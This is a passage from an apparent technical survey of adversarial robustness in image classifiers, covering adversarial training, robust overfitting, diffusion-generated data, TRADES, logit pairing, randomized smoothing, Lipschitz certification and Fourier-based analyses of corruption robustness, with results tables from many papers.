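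These results encouraged the idea that robust networks see images the way people do. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, tested this with four of the most robust ImageNet networks. For each image, they chose two networks and assigned each a different target class, such as "lion" and "race car". A search program then adjusted the inputs to an image generator until each network confidently classified the resulting image as its own target. They made 1,008 such images and asked 60 people to choose between the two classes.

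Each network correctly predicted people's choices on its own disputed images 48.6% to 51.3% of the time, about the same as guessing. The majority opinion of other participants was correct 85.0% to 86.8% of the time. However, the networks' average had to be close to 50%, because exactly one of the two disagreeing networks can match each human answer. The result shows that none of the four was closer to people than the others. A more informative test compared people with 17 other robust networks that weren't used to make the images. These networks agreed with individual participants 67.3% of the time, while participants agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. Adversarial training can therefore give a network gradients that make sense to people without making its category boundaries match theirs.

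### Robust overfitting

With ordinary training, researchers usually train for as long as they can, because accuracy on new images keeps improving or levels off. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found that this fails for adversarial training. They repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment of Mądry and colleagues and measured errors on perturbed test images throughout. The error rate fell to 43.2% shortly after the 100th pass through the data, when the training schedule first reduced the size of the weight updates. It then rose to 51.4% by the end, although the loss on perturbed training images kept falling. They call this robust overfitting, and found it on every dataset they tried:

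| Dataset and ℓ∞ budget | Lowest error under attack | Error at the end of training |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN, 8/255 | 39.0% | 45.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 43.2% | 51.4% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 71.9% | 78.6% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 62.7% | 85.5% |

The simplest remedy is to stop training when robust accuracy is highest. Rice and colleagues concluded that early stopping could match almost all the recent improvements, which casts doubt on several years of reported progress. For example, TRADES, a training loss that balances accuracy on clean and perturbed images, had reported an error rate of 43.4% under attack, which looked like a large improvement on the original method. But the original method reaches 43.2% if training stops early, and TRADES itself ends at 50.6% if training continues. The 43.2% figure is slightly optimistic because Rice and colleagues used the test set to choose the stopping point.

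Rice and colleagues tried other standard remedies for overfitting, including weight penalties, masking out parts of images, blending pairs of images, smoother training schedules and networks of different sizes. None of these did significantly better than early stopping. Only adding extra unlabelled images sometimes gave a more robust network, but the results were erratic during training. A network can apparently memorise how to resist perturbations of its particular training images, so training on worst-case perturbations needs more images than ordinary training does.

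### The loss of clean accuracy

Papers on adversarial training usually report the clean accuracy of the robust network without saying how accurate it would have been with ordinary training. Bunzel calculated the difference for 184 of the 186 models on RobustBench, using published results for ordinary networks of the same or a similar design:

| Benchmark | Mean clean accuracy of robust models | Mean loss, in percentage points | Largest loss, in percentage points |
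|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 87.49% | 7.59 | 15.76 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 budget 0.5 | 91.79% | 3.50 | 7.98 |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 66.61% | 17.47 | 34.48 |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 73.12% | 8.52 | 20.51 |

Only two models were more accurate than their ordinary counterparts, each by about 0.4 points. The CIFAR-100 figure is the least certain, because most of its comparisons use an ordinary model with a related design, not the same one. For the ten models with an exact match, accuracy was lower by an average of 13.96 points.

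These averages include old models, and the best recent ones lose less accuracy. On clean images, the leading network on RobustBench's main CIFAR-10 list is only about one point less accurate than the list's ordinarily trained network. But this comparison understates the accuracy lost to adversarial training, because the leading network is much larger and was trained on 300 million extra images. The best ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 classifiers reach 99.5%, nearly six points above the average of the ten most robust models.

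Some researchers recover clean accuracy by combining an ordinary network with a robust one. MixedNUTS, a 2024 method, blends the two networks' outputs. It gives up some robustness to reach a clean accuracy of 95.19% on CIFAR-10, where its robust accuracy is 69.71%.

In the toy problem of Tsipras and colleagues, more data cannot remove the conflict between accuracy and robustness. On real benchmarks, however, extra training images have raised both at once. A shortage of data must therefore have caused much of the accuracy loss in earlier models, although some conflict may remain even with unlimited data.

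### Generated training images

Collecting suitable extra photographs is difficult, so researchers began to generate them with diffusion models. These networks learn to remove noise from images. Starting from pure noise and removing a little at a time, they can produce new pictures. RobustBench makes it possible to compare the effect of different extra images on one design, WideResNet-70-16, which has 70 layers and 16 times the usual number of filters in each:

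| Extra images for CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| None (2020) | 85.29% | 57.14% |
| Real photographs from other sources (2020) | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| 100 million from an early diffusion model (2021) | 88.74% | 66.10% |
| 50 million from a better diffusion model (2023) | 93.25% | 70.69% |

The last result comes from *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (Wang, Pang and colleagues, 2023). Their diffusion model learned only from the CIFAR-10 training images. People could not tell its images from those of the earlier model, but the new images helped considerably more in training. A smaller network trained with one million of them reached a robust accuracy of 63.35%, almost equal to the 63.38% that the same design reached with 100 million of the old ones, and its clean accuracy was 3.6 points higher. The researchers selected this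 million from five million by keeping the 20% in each class that an ordinary classifier scored highest.

Every pass used 50,000 images, 20% or 30% of them originals, no matter how many had been generated. But the researchers trained for more passes when they had more generated images, using 400 or 800 passes with one million and 2,000 in the run with 50 million that reached 70.69%. With ten inner steps per image, that run needed about 1.1 billion gradient calculations. Some of its improvement therefore comes from longer training, which was possible because the generated images eliminated robust overfitting.

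A diffusion model trained on the same photographs as the classifier adds no new information. It seems to help by supplying so many variations that the classifier cannot memorise them. Results on Tiny-ImageNet suggest that this benefit is limited. Robust accuracy rose from 21.56% to 23.40% with a diffusion model trained only on Tiny-ImageNet, and to 31.30% with one trained on the much larger ImageNet. The additional real photographs therefore helped, even though they influenced the classifier only through the generated images.

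### Alignment with diffusion features

In *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (February 2026), Huang, Chen and Lin also used the diffusion model's internal representations. To remove noise from a picture of a dog, a diffusion model must represent the dog in a way that noise does not disrupt. A linear classifier trained on these representations withstood small perturbations better than an ordinary network, but not well enough to replace adversarial training.

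They therefore used the signals as a guide for the classifier. For each training image x, they computed the usual adversarial image x′ and gave it to the classifier. They also added a little noise to the unperturbed image and gave it to a frozen diffusion model, together with the correct class. The training loss was

L = L_adv − λ · cos( P(h(x′)), g(x + noise) )

Here L_adv is the adversarial training loss, h(x′) is the classifier's internal response, g is the diffusion model's internal response, and cos is cosine similarity. P is a small network that translates between the two responses, and λ was 1.2. The second term lowers the loss when the classifier's response to an attacked image resembles the diffusion model's response to the original. The finished classifier doesn't need P or the diffusion model, so it runs as fast as before.

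| Network | Generated images | Clean accuracy without and with alignment | Robust accuracy without and with alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-34-10 | None | 84.62% → 89.18% | 55.27% → 57.71% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10 | 20 million | 92.44% → 93.17% | 67.31% → 67.86% |
| CIFAR-10, vision transformer | 50 million | 94.35% → 95.13% | 71.31% → 72.03% |
| ImageNet, ConvNeXt-B (convolutional) | 4 million | 74.40% → 76.30% | 54.34% → 56.42% |
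| ImageNet, vision transformer | 4 million | 74.67% → 76.86% | 54.88% → 55.53% |

Alignment improved both kinds of accuracy in every case, with budgets of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, the gains were much smaller for networks already trained on many generated images. The vision transformer reached 71.31% without alignment and 72.03% with it, so most of its accuracy comes from its design and the 50 million images. The ImageNet networks also benefited from starting with weights trained on a large collection of other pictures.

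Diffusion models train on noisy images, so Huang, Chen and Lin tested whether another network trained on noisy images would be an equally good guide. They trained the same type of network to classify noisy images instead of cleaning them, then used it as the guide for a WideResNet-28-10 with one million generated images. Robust accuracy was 62.62%, compared with 64.09% with the diffusion model as the guide and 63.35% with no guide. The substitute also made the classifier more sensitive to middle and high frequencies. Learning to reconstruct the picture therefore seems to matter, although this control covered only one classifier design.

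A further analysis suggests that the two uses of diffusion models have different effects, with generated images concentrating the useful information in a classifier's internal signals and alignment making the classifier use more of its capacity. The researchers ranked the directions in these signals by how much the signals vary along them and kept only the top ones. An adversarially trained network needed 14 directions to keep 99% of its clean accuracy. Adding generated images reduced this to 11, while adding alignment raised it to 42.

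Restoring progressively weaker directions raised accuracy under attack at first and then lowered it. This suggests that perturbations work disproportionately through directions in which ordinary images vary little. Tanay and Griffin had proposed that linear classifiers have the same weakness in their inputs.

### Current records

Other models have achieved higher robust accuracy than those of Huang, Chen and Lin. The leader on RobustBench's main CIFAR-10 list comes from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024), and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) confirms that it was still first in June 2026. For ImageNet, the model list that Croce and colleagues distribute begins with MIMIR, which combines adversarial training with learning to fill in hidden parts of images.

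| Benchmark | Leading entry | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Bartoldson and colleagues | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 budget 0.5 | Wang, Pang and colleagues | 95.54% | 84.97% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | Wang, Pang and colleagues | 75.22% | 42.66% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | MIMIR | 78.62% | 59.68% |

The aligned vision transformer is 1.7 points less robust than the CIFAR-10 leader but 1.5 points more accurate on clean images. On ImageNet, the aligned ConvNeXt-B trails MIMIR by about three points, but MIMIR's network is roughly twice as large. The best network of similar size on the list scores 56.16%, slightly below Huang, Chen and Lin's 56.42%.

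The ImageNet list also omits a much stronger result. Wang, Li and colleagues trained a vision transformer with about a billion weights on more than a billion captioned pictures from the web. Most of these pictures have no class label, so the network learned to match each perturbed picture with its caption. After a final stage of training on full-size images, it had a clean accuracy of 83.9% and a robust accuracy of 71.0% under AutoAttack at 4/255. Training it took about 12 times as much computation as training the previous best ImageNet model. They estimate that it would have taken about 250 times as much if they had not used small images and weak attacks early in training.

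## Training for unchanged outputs

An invariance objective penalises a network for changing its output when its input changes in a specified way. This teaches the network that the change does not matter more directly than adversarial training does. Adversarial training supplies the correct label for each perturbed image, but its loss does not compare the network's output for that image with its output for the original.

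Suppose a network gives a photograph of a cat the probabilities 0.6 for "cat", 0.3 for "dog" and 0.1 for "truck", and a slight alteration swaps the last two. The cross-entropy loss for the label "cat" is 0.51 in both cases, so adding the altered picture to the training set under the same label would not penalise the swap. An invariance objective would. A common choice is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the original probabilities p with the new ones q:

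KL(p, q) = Σ pⱼ · log(pⱼ / qⱼ)

It is zero when nothing changes and 0.22 in this example. Researchers can also apply it to unlabelled pictures. However, a network that gives every image the same output makes it zero, so researchers have to combine it with a loss that rewards correct answers.

### Stability training

Zheng, Song and colleagues (2016), in *Improving the Robustness of Deep Neural Networks via Stability Training*, wanted networks to tolerate ordinary image processing such as JPEG compression, resizing and cropping. In one of their examples, two neighbouring video frames of a fox looked identical, but a network gave "fox" a score of 27% for one and 63% for the other. Their training loss is

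L = L₀(x, y) + α · D( f(x), f(x′) )

where L₀ is the usual classification loss, f(x) is the network's output, x′ is a copy of the image with random Gaussian noise, D measures the difference between the two outputs, and α sets the strength of the penalty.

Stability training applies the classification loss only to the original image, whereas data augmentation adds altered images to the training set under the same label. When Zheng and colleagues tried augmentation with noise on an image-ranking task, the network's score fell from 7,312 to 6,300 with a noise level of 0.1 and to 5,065 with 0.2. The network fitted the noisy images poorly and got worse at the original task. *Achieving Generalizable Robustness of Deep Neural Networks by Stability Training* (Laermann, Samek and Strodthoff, 2019) compared the two approaches on ImageNet and found that stability training matched or beat augmentation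 on specific transformations and depended less on careful tuning.

### TRADES

Random noise seldom finds the directions in which a network is fragile, so a network can be stable under noise and still fail under attack. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, replaced the noisy copy with the worst one within the budget. They began by splitting the error under attack into two parts:

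robust error = natural error + boundary error

Natural error is the share of images that the network gets wrong without any perturbation. Boundary error is the share that it gets right but that an allowed perturbation can push across the decision boundary. One of their CIFAR-10 networks had a natural error of 15.1% and a boundary error of 28.3%, for a total of 43.4%.

Their loss, TRADES, has one term for each part:

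L(f(x), y) + β · max over allowed δ of L( f(x), f(x + δ) )

The first term rewards the correct answer on the original image. The second penalises the largest change in output that an attacker can cause, whether or not the original answer was correct. In the min-max objective of Mądry and colleagues, the attacker instead tries to move the output away from the label. PGD approximates the maximum in the second term, starting from a tiny random change because the gradient of the difference between the two outputs is zero at the original image.

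The weight β sets the balance between the two errors. When Zhang and colleagues raised it from 0.1 to 5 for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, accuracy under PGD rose from 26.5% to 50.6%, while clean accuracy fell from 91.3% to 81.7%. They illustrate this trade-off with inputs on a line from 0 to 1 whose label alternates at every interval of length ε. The perfect classifier has no natural error, but an attacker can move any input into a neighbouring interval, so its robust error is 100%. A classifier that always gives the same answer is wrong half the time, with or without an attack. As β grows, the objective increasingly favours this constant classifier.

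Zhang and colleagues also ran stability training on CIFAR-10, which allows a comparison under PGD with 20 steps and a budget of about 8/255:

| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Stability training (random noise) | 94.64% | 0.15% |
| Min-max objective of Mądry and colleagues | 87.30% | 47.04% |
| TRADES, β = 1 | 88.64% | 49.14% |
| TRADES, β = 6 | 84.92% | 56.61% |

Stability training and TRADES both compare the outputs for two versions of an image, so the large difference between them comes mainly from how they choose the altered version. The advantage of TRADES over the min-max objective is much less certain, since Rice and colleagues found that early stopping removes nearly all of that advantage.

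### The failure of logit pairing

A network's scores before the softmax function are also known as logits. Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018), in *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, proposed adding a penalty to adversarial training for differences between the scores z of an image and those of its perturbed version x′:

L_adv + λ · ‖z(x) − z(x′)‖₂

On ImageNet, they reported 27.9% accuracy at a budget of 16/255, compared with 3.9% for their version of adversarial training alone. The attacks targeted particular wrong classes and took at most ten steps.

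Some of their other results should have raised suspicion, because two methods that give the network no information about which changes to ignore also seemed to make it robust. Pairing the scores of two randomly chosen clean images, usually of different classes, seemed to work on MNIST and SVHN. Penalising large scores worked even better on MNIST.

Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018), in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, attacked the ImageNet network that Kannan and colleagues had released. Raising the number of PGD steps from 20 to 100 reduced its accuracy considerably. With up to 1,000 steps, the network was correct on 0.6% of images and gave the attacker's chosen class on 98.6%. Kannan and colleagues accepted this result but said their published figures came from different networks, which they had not released.

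Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018), in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, trained their own networks with each method. They found that the loss often had many local peaks around an image, so PGD could get stuck on a low one. Their strongest attack took larger steps, ran for longer and started from many random points. These are their CIFAR-10 results at a budget of 16/255, twice the usual size:

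| Training | Clean accuracy | PGD, 10 steps | PGD, 400 steps, 100 starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 83.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Pairing of random clean images | 73.9% | 2.8% | 0.0% |
| Penalty on large scores | 81.7% | 27.0% | 1.7% |
| Adversarial training on a half-clean mixture | 73.8% | 18.6% | 7.3% |
| The same with adversarial logit pairing | 70.4% | 21.8% | 10.5% |

On MNIST, training with the penalty on large scores gave 70.6% accuracy under a standard attack but 5.0% under the strongest one, which used 10,000 starting points. Adversarial logit pairing still helped slightly in some settings. It raised accuracy by about three points when used with the half-clean mixture above, but not when all the training images were adversarial.

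*Improved Adversarial Robustness via Logit Regularization Methods* (2019) offers a partial explanation by treating the pairing term as, in part, a penalty on the size of the scores. Halving every score would halve the pairing penalty without changing any answer, so a network can lower the penalty without moving its decision boundary away from the images.

### Consistency losses

Other methods use alterations that people can see. Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues (2019), in *AugMix*, pass each image through three short chains of operations such as rotation and shifting, blend the results with random weights, and blend the outcome with the original. They make two such versions of each image. If p₀, p₁ and p₂ are the network's probabilities for the original and the two versions, and M is their average, the consistency loss is

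JS = ( KL(p₀, M) + KL(p₁, M) + KL(p₂, M) ) / 3

This is the Jensen–Shannon divergence. Unlike the KL divergence, it has an upper limit.

Hendrycks and colleagues tested their networks on CIFAR-10-C, a version of the test set with 15 kinds of corruption, including noise, blur and fog. They kept these corruptions out of training. By adding the parts of the method one at a time, they measured how much the consistency loss contributes beyond the altered images themselves:

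| Training of a WideResNet | Error on CIFAR-10-C |
|---|---|
| Standard | 26.9% |
| Random alterations, same label | 17.0% |
| Random alterations and consistency loss | 14.7% |
| Blended alterations, same label | 13.1% |
| Blended alterations and consistency loss | 11.2% |

Most of the improvement comes from the altered images, and the consistency loss lowers the error by about two more points. Clean accuracy hardly changed. The method also made the network much less sensitive to single waves of middle and high frequency, which made the standard network misclassify over 80% of images. This robustness may not extend to perturbations computed for each image, since Absum showed that a network can resist single waves and still be vulnerable to PGD.

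Researchers have since added consistency losses to adversarial training. *Robust Alignment* (2026) describes one such method, Cons-AT, which alters an image in two ordinary ways, attacks both versions, and penalises differences between the network's two outputs. Huang, Chen and Lin's alignment method is related, but uses a diffusion model's response as the target. Adding it to adversarial training modestly improved robust accuracy.

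### Random noise and a guaranteed radius

Training on noisy images is the simplest way to teach a network to ignore noise, but it gives little protection against an attacker. Sutton and colleagues found that even large random perturbations during training barely reduced the vulnerability of their CIFAR-10 networks and greatly reduced their accuracy. Noise helps much more if the classifier also adds it at test time.

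Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, start with any classifier f and build a second one, g, by majority vote. To classify an image, g adds fresh Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ many times, runs f on each noisy copy and returns the most common answer. If f gives the top class with probability at least p, where p is above one half, then no perturbation with an ℓ2 length below

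R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can change the answer of g. As before, Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard bell curve's cumulative share.

The proof considers the worst classifier that is consistent with p. A perturbation δ shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies. It does the most damage if f has a flat boundary at right angles to δ, with all the wrong answers on the side towards which the cloud moves. The top class's share of the vote then falls to

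Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖₂/σ )

which stays above one half as long as δ is shorter than R. Any other classifier with the same p does at least as well, so the guarantee holds whatever the network's design. Ford and colleagues' estimate for ordinary networks has the same form but assumes a flat boundary, which the guarantee for the vote does not.

With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p) is about 2.33, so R is about 1.16. An attacker who spreads a change of this length evenly over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image can alter each by 1.16/√3072, or about 5/255. On a 224 by 224 colour image, the figure is 1.16/√150528, which is less than 1/255. These are well below the usual ℓ∞ budgets of 8/255 and 4/255. Larger pictures stay recognisable under heavier noise, so a designer can raise σ to compensate, but the vote then becomes less accurate. Cohen and colleagues reported these results for ImageNet:

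| Noise level σ | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 67% | 49% at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 |
| 0.50 | 57% | 37% at a radius of 1.0, 19% at 2.0 |
| 1.00 | 44% | 12% at a radius of 3.0 |

Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the classifier gets right with a guarantee that covers the stated radius. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026) explains that it is a lower bound on robust accuracy, so a better attack can't reduce it.

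Nobody can calculate p exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it from 100,000 noisy copies of each image. This took 110 seconds per ImageNet image and leaves a 0.1% chance that the stated radius is wrong. Even if the network classifies every copy the same way, the largest radius they can certify is a little under 4σ. Classification without a certificate needs far fewer copies. With 100, it took 0.15 seconds per image, though the classifier declined to answer for 12% of images.

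Smoothing uses noise much longer than the adversarial perturbation. In the CIFAR-10 example, the typical noise has a length of about 28, some 24 times the guaranteed radius, and errors are common enough to count. Sutton and colleagues object that certifying robustness with random noise is inefficient, because in high dimensions it can take exponentially many samples to find one that causes an error, but their objection applies to noise about as long as the perturbation. The guarantee covers only the vote, and f may be as fragile as before.

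The vote is accurate only if f can recognise very noisy images, so Cohen and colleagues trained f on images with the same level of noise. A consistency loss between noisy copies of an image can help further. On MNIST with σ = 0.25, *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) lists a certified accuracy at radius 0.75 of 69.0% for plain smoothing and 96.0% with consistency training. The gap probably overstates the benefit. Plain smoothing was more accurate at σ = 0.5, even at radius zero, which suggests that its training at σ = 0.25 went badly.

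More recent work avoids training the classifier on noise by using a diffusion model to clean each noisy copy. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) does this on ImageNet with a pretrained classifier whose ordinary accuracy is 88.6%. In 2023, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues used the same combination to certify 71% accuracy at a radius of 0.5, compared with 49% in 2019.

### Guarantees without noise

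A network can also be designed to guarantee that small enough perturbations won't change its answer. If no layer can increase the distance between two inputs, a perturbation of length r changes the difference between any two class scores by at most √2 · r. So if the top class leads by 0.6, no perturbation shorter than 0.42 can change the answer. This is a Lipschitz bound, and checking it for an input takes only one run of the network.

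*Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025) compares a network of this kind, BRONet-L, with SABR, a training method that bounds the effect of ℓ∞ perturbations. These are the CIFAR-10 results:

| Method and budget | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| BRONet-L, ℓ2 length 0.14 | 81.6% | 70.6% |
| BRONet-L, ℓ2 length 0.28 | 81.6% | 57.2% |
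| BRONet-L, ℓ2 length 0.42 | 81.6% | 42.5% |
| SABR, ℓ∞ budget 2/255 | 79.5% | 62.6% |
| SABR, ℓ∞ budget 8/255 | 52.0% | 35.3% |

The largest radius for BRONet-L is below the standard ℓ2 budget of 0.5. At 8/255, SABR's certified accuracy is less than half the 73.71% that the leading adversarially trained network achieves under attack. The SABR network's accuracy under attack was 35.7%, almost the same as its certified accuracy, so the difference arises because the network is much less robust, not because the proofs are loose. Training a network to be easy to certify seems to limit what it can learn.

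*LipNeXt* (2026) extends Lipschitz designs to more than a billion weights. It beats earlier methods of this kind on every measure of clean and certified accuracy for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, except on CIFAR-10 at the 0.42 radius, where the older AOL design certifies 49.0%.

### Choosing what to ignore

In all these methods, a designer must specify which changes should not matter, and a poor choice can teach a network to ignore something important. Hendrycks and colleagues warn, for example, that changing the colours in a photograph of a bird can make the bird look like a different species.

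Even ordinary networks ignore some important changes. In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (2018), Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues showed that they could replace the class-specific content of almost any MNIST or ImageNet picture without changing a network's hidden activations. They attributed this to the cross-entropy loss, which doesn't require a network to use all the evidence for a class.

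Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, found that training for robustness can make networks more likely to miss changes that matter. They looked for small changes to MNIST digits that alter the label people give but not the network's answer. Their program took a digit, found the most similar training image from another class after small shifts and rotations, and moved the digit towards it within a limit on how much each pixel could change. They also edited 50 digits by hand, then asked 40 people to label both sets of images. When the limit was 0.4 of the brightness range, people gave a new label to 37% of the program's images and 88% of the handmade ones.

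They then tested a network with a certified accuracy of 87% at the same budget. On the program's 100 images, the network gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people only 63% of the time. On the handmade images, it agreed with people 12% of the time, about as often as guessing would. The certificate was mathematically correct, but it guaranteed an unchanged label even for images whose correct label had changed.

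MNIST makes this kind of failure easy because its digits are almost entirely black and white. A network that rounds every pixel to black or white can undo any change smaller than half the brightness range. It will also erase a faint new stroke that turns a 3 into an 8 for a human reader. Since the original dataset contains few such strokes, ignoring them does not lower test accuracy.

The robust networks did worse than an ordinary one. When images were changed within a budget of 0.3 and people gave them a new label, the ordinary network also gave the new label 33% of the time, while one adversarially trained with that budget never did. The number of images was small, but Tramèr and colleagues found a similar pattern when they varied the training budget. Even budgets below 0.1 made networks more likely to miss these changes. Adding small rotations and shifts to the training attacks helped,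 although networks trained with large budgets still did worse than the ordinary one.

A better budget cannot fully solve the problem. In one ImageNet example, a change with an ℓ2 length of 19 replaces a goldfinch with a pineapple, while random noise of the same length is imperceptible. A network that ignores all changes of this length will fail to recognise the pineapple, but with a smaller budget it may still respond to some harmless changes. An ideal distance measure would always place images of the same class closer together than images of different classes. Tramèr and colleagues proved that constructing one is as hard as solving the classification task, because anyone who had it could classify a new image perfectly by finding its nearest labelled neighbour.

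This conflict matters less at the budgets commonly used for photographs. On CIFAR-10, the smallest ℓ∞ changes that Tramèr and colleagues cite as reliably fooling people are 25/255, about three times the standard limit. The conflict should become more serious as researchers train for larger budgets.

One response is to protect the important parts of each image during training. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) tests networks trained this way with AutoAttack at budgets from 1/255 to 8/255, allowing the attacker to change any part of the image. It reports gains in both clean and robust accuracy. But the approach requires a person or another network to identify the important parts correctly.

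## Whether resistance to one pattern carries over to others

Training can make a network resist perturbations of a chosen kind and size, but researchers disagree about what the network learns from it. It might learn to ignore artificial patterns in general, much as people do, or it might learn only the statistics of the patterns in its training set, in which case a new pattern would confuse it as badly as before. Either way, it would do well on the training patterns, so only tests with other patterns can distinguish between the two possibilities.

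### Two kinds of random noise

*Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* (Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues, 2018) reports such a test with random noise. The researchers sorted ImageNet photographs into 16 everyday categories, such as dog, car and chair, so a random guess is right 6.25% of the time. People saw each picture for 200 milliseconds, followed by a patch of noise that limits further processing in the brain, and then clicked on a category. The researchers collected 82,880 judgements on twelve kinds of distortion, with five or six people in most experiments.

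Three pretrained networks matched people on minor colour changes but did worse on the other distortions. The gap was especially large for uniform noise, which adds a random amount to every pixel. *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?* (2023) notes that people were 50% to 60% correct at a noise level where the networks were essentially at chance. One network, ResNet-152, classified almost every very noisy picture as a bottle. *Comparing deep neural networks against humans* (2017) suggests that people see noise as a layer in front of the object, while networks may process it as part of the object's surface.

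Geirhos and colleagues trained ResNet-50 networks from scratch on distorted pictures. Each network beat people by a large margin on the distortion it had trained on. But a network trained on salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white, scored close to chance on uniform noise, and a network trained on uniform noise did equally badly on salt-and-pepper noise. Training on more kinds of distortion hardly helped: two networks trained on eight distortions, with one of the two noises left out, scored 11% to 14% on the missing noise, compared with over 70% for a network trained on it.

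The two kinds of noise look much alike to people, but that comparison was informal, because the researchers did not measure human accuracy on salt-and-pepper noise. The test was also severe, because they turned the pictures grey and cut their contrast to 30% before adding uniform noise.

### Fourier heat maps

Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, looked for a rule that would predict which distortions a given kind of training helps with. Their main tool, the Fourier heat map, shows how sensitive a network is to each spatial frequency. For each frequency (i, j), they construct a wave U with an ℓ2 length of 1. Its Fourier transform is zero except at that frequency and its mirror image, which every real-valued wave also occupies. They add the wave to a test image x:

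x′ = x + r · v · U(i, j)

Here v sets the strength, and r is +1 or −1, chosen at random for each colour channel. The network's error rate over many images altered this way determines the colour of one point on the map, which has the lowest frequencies at its centre.

The CIFAR-10 experiments used 1,000 images per wave and v = 4, which changes each colour value by about 32 brightness steps on average. This is four times the usual adversarial budget of 8/255, but the waves are not optimised against any particular image.

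Yin and colleagues compared an ordinary network with one trained on Gaussian noise and one trained adversarially. The ordinary network made many errors when the noise was at any but the lowest frequencies. The other two were far less sensitive to high frequencies but slightly more sensitive to the very lowest. A second test used random noise of fixed magnitude, filtered to different frequency bands. The ordinary network made many more errors than the other two in high bands, but fewer than half as many as either in the lowest band.

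In *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models*, Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo (2023) found that the frequencies a network is sensitive to vary with its dataset, training method and design. They measured sensitivity by taking the Fourier transform of the gradient with respect to the image, which avoids testing the waves one by one. In *Understanding robustness and generalization of artificial neural networks through Fourier masks*, Karantzas, Besier and colleagues (2022) learned which frequencies a network needs to keep its performance. In their small study of grey images from five classes, adversarial training and training on rescaled pictures shifted this reliance towards low frequencies, but training on rotated pictures shifted it towards high ones. Training for one kind of change therefore does not necessarily prepare a network for another.

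### Gains on noise and losses on fog

Ford and colleagues had already noticed that noise training and adversarial training make networks worse at recognising objects in fog or at low contrast. Yin and colleagues explain this by frequency. Compared with photographs, random noise has a lot of high-frequency energy, and blur removes fine detail, while fog and contrast changes mainly affect low frequencies. A network that learns to rely on low frequencies should gain on noise and blur and lose on fog and contrast. These are some of their accuracies on CIFAR-10-C:

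| Test images | Ordinary training | Gaussian noise | Adversarial training | AutoAugment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 96.3% | 93.7% | 87.3% | 96.9% |
| Shot noise (like grain in dim light) | 67.7% | 92.3% | 82.8% | 78.3% |
| Impulse noise (like salt and pepper) | 54.3% | 83.1% | 68.8% | 85.6% |
| Glass blur | 56.8% | 80.5% | 80.2% | 76.2% |
| Changed contrast | 82.3% | 57.0% | 77.0% | 95.3% |
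| Fog | 90.0% | 71.9% | 72.6% | 94.6% |
| Average of all 15 corruptions | 77.3% | 82.9% | 81.0% | 86.1% |

Adversarial training and noise training both nearly tripled the error rate in fog, from 10% to about 28%. It is less clear whether adversarial training hurt accuracy when the contrast changed, because that network was also much less accurate on unaltered images. It kept 88% of its accuracy on unaltered images, slightly more than the ordinary network's 85%. Noise training did make the network more sensitive to contrast changes, since it kept only 61%.

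Training on Gaussian noise raised accuracy on impulse noise from 54.3% to 83.1%, and on ImageNet from 42.1% to 67.9%, so resistance to one kind of random noise can carry over to another. These impulse-noise results conflict with those of Geirhos and colleagues. The corruption benchmark averages over five levels of severity, some of them mild, which may partly explain the disagreement.

Frequency does not predict every result. Yin and colleagues trained a network on random noise with the same average strength as fog at every frequency. The network became more resistant to low-frequency waves, as expected, but worse at recognising objects in fog. Its accuracy fell from 96.1% to 90.9% in the lightest fog and from 74.3% to 46.3% in the heaviest. The researchers suggest that networks can easily learn to ignore high frequencies but not low ones, because low frequencies carry so much of the information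 in photographs. Fog and fog-like noise can also look quite different even when they have the same average strength at every frequency, because their waves can line up differently.

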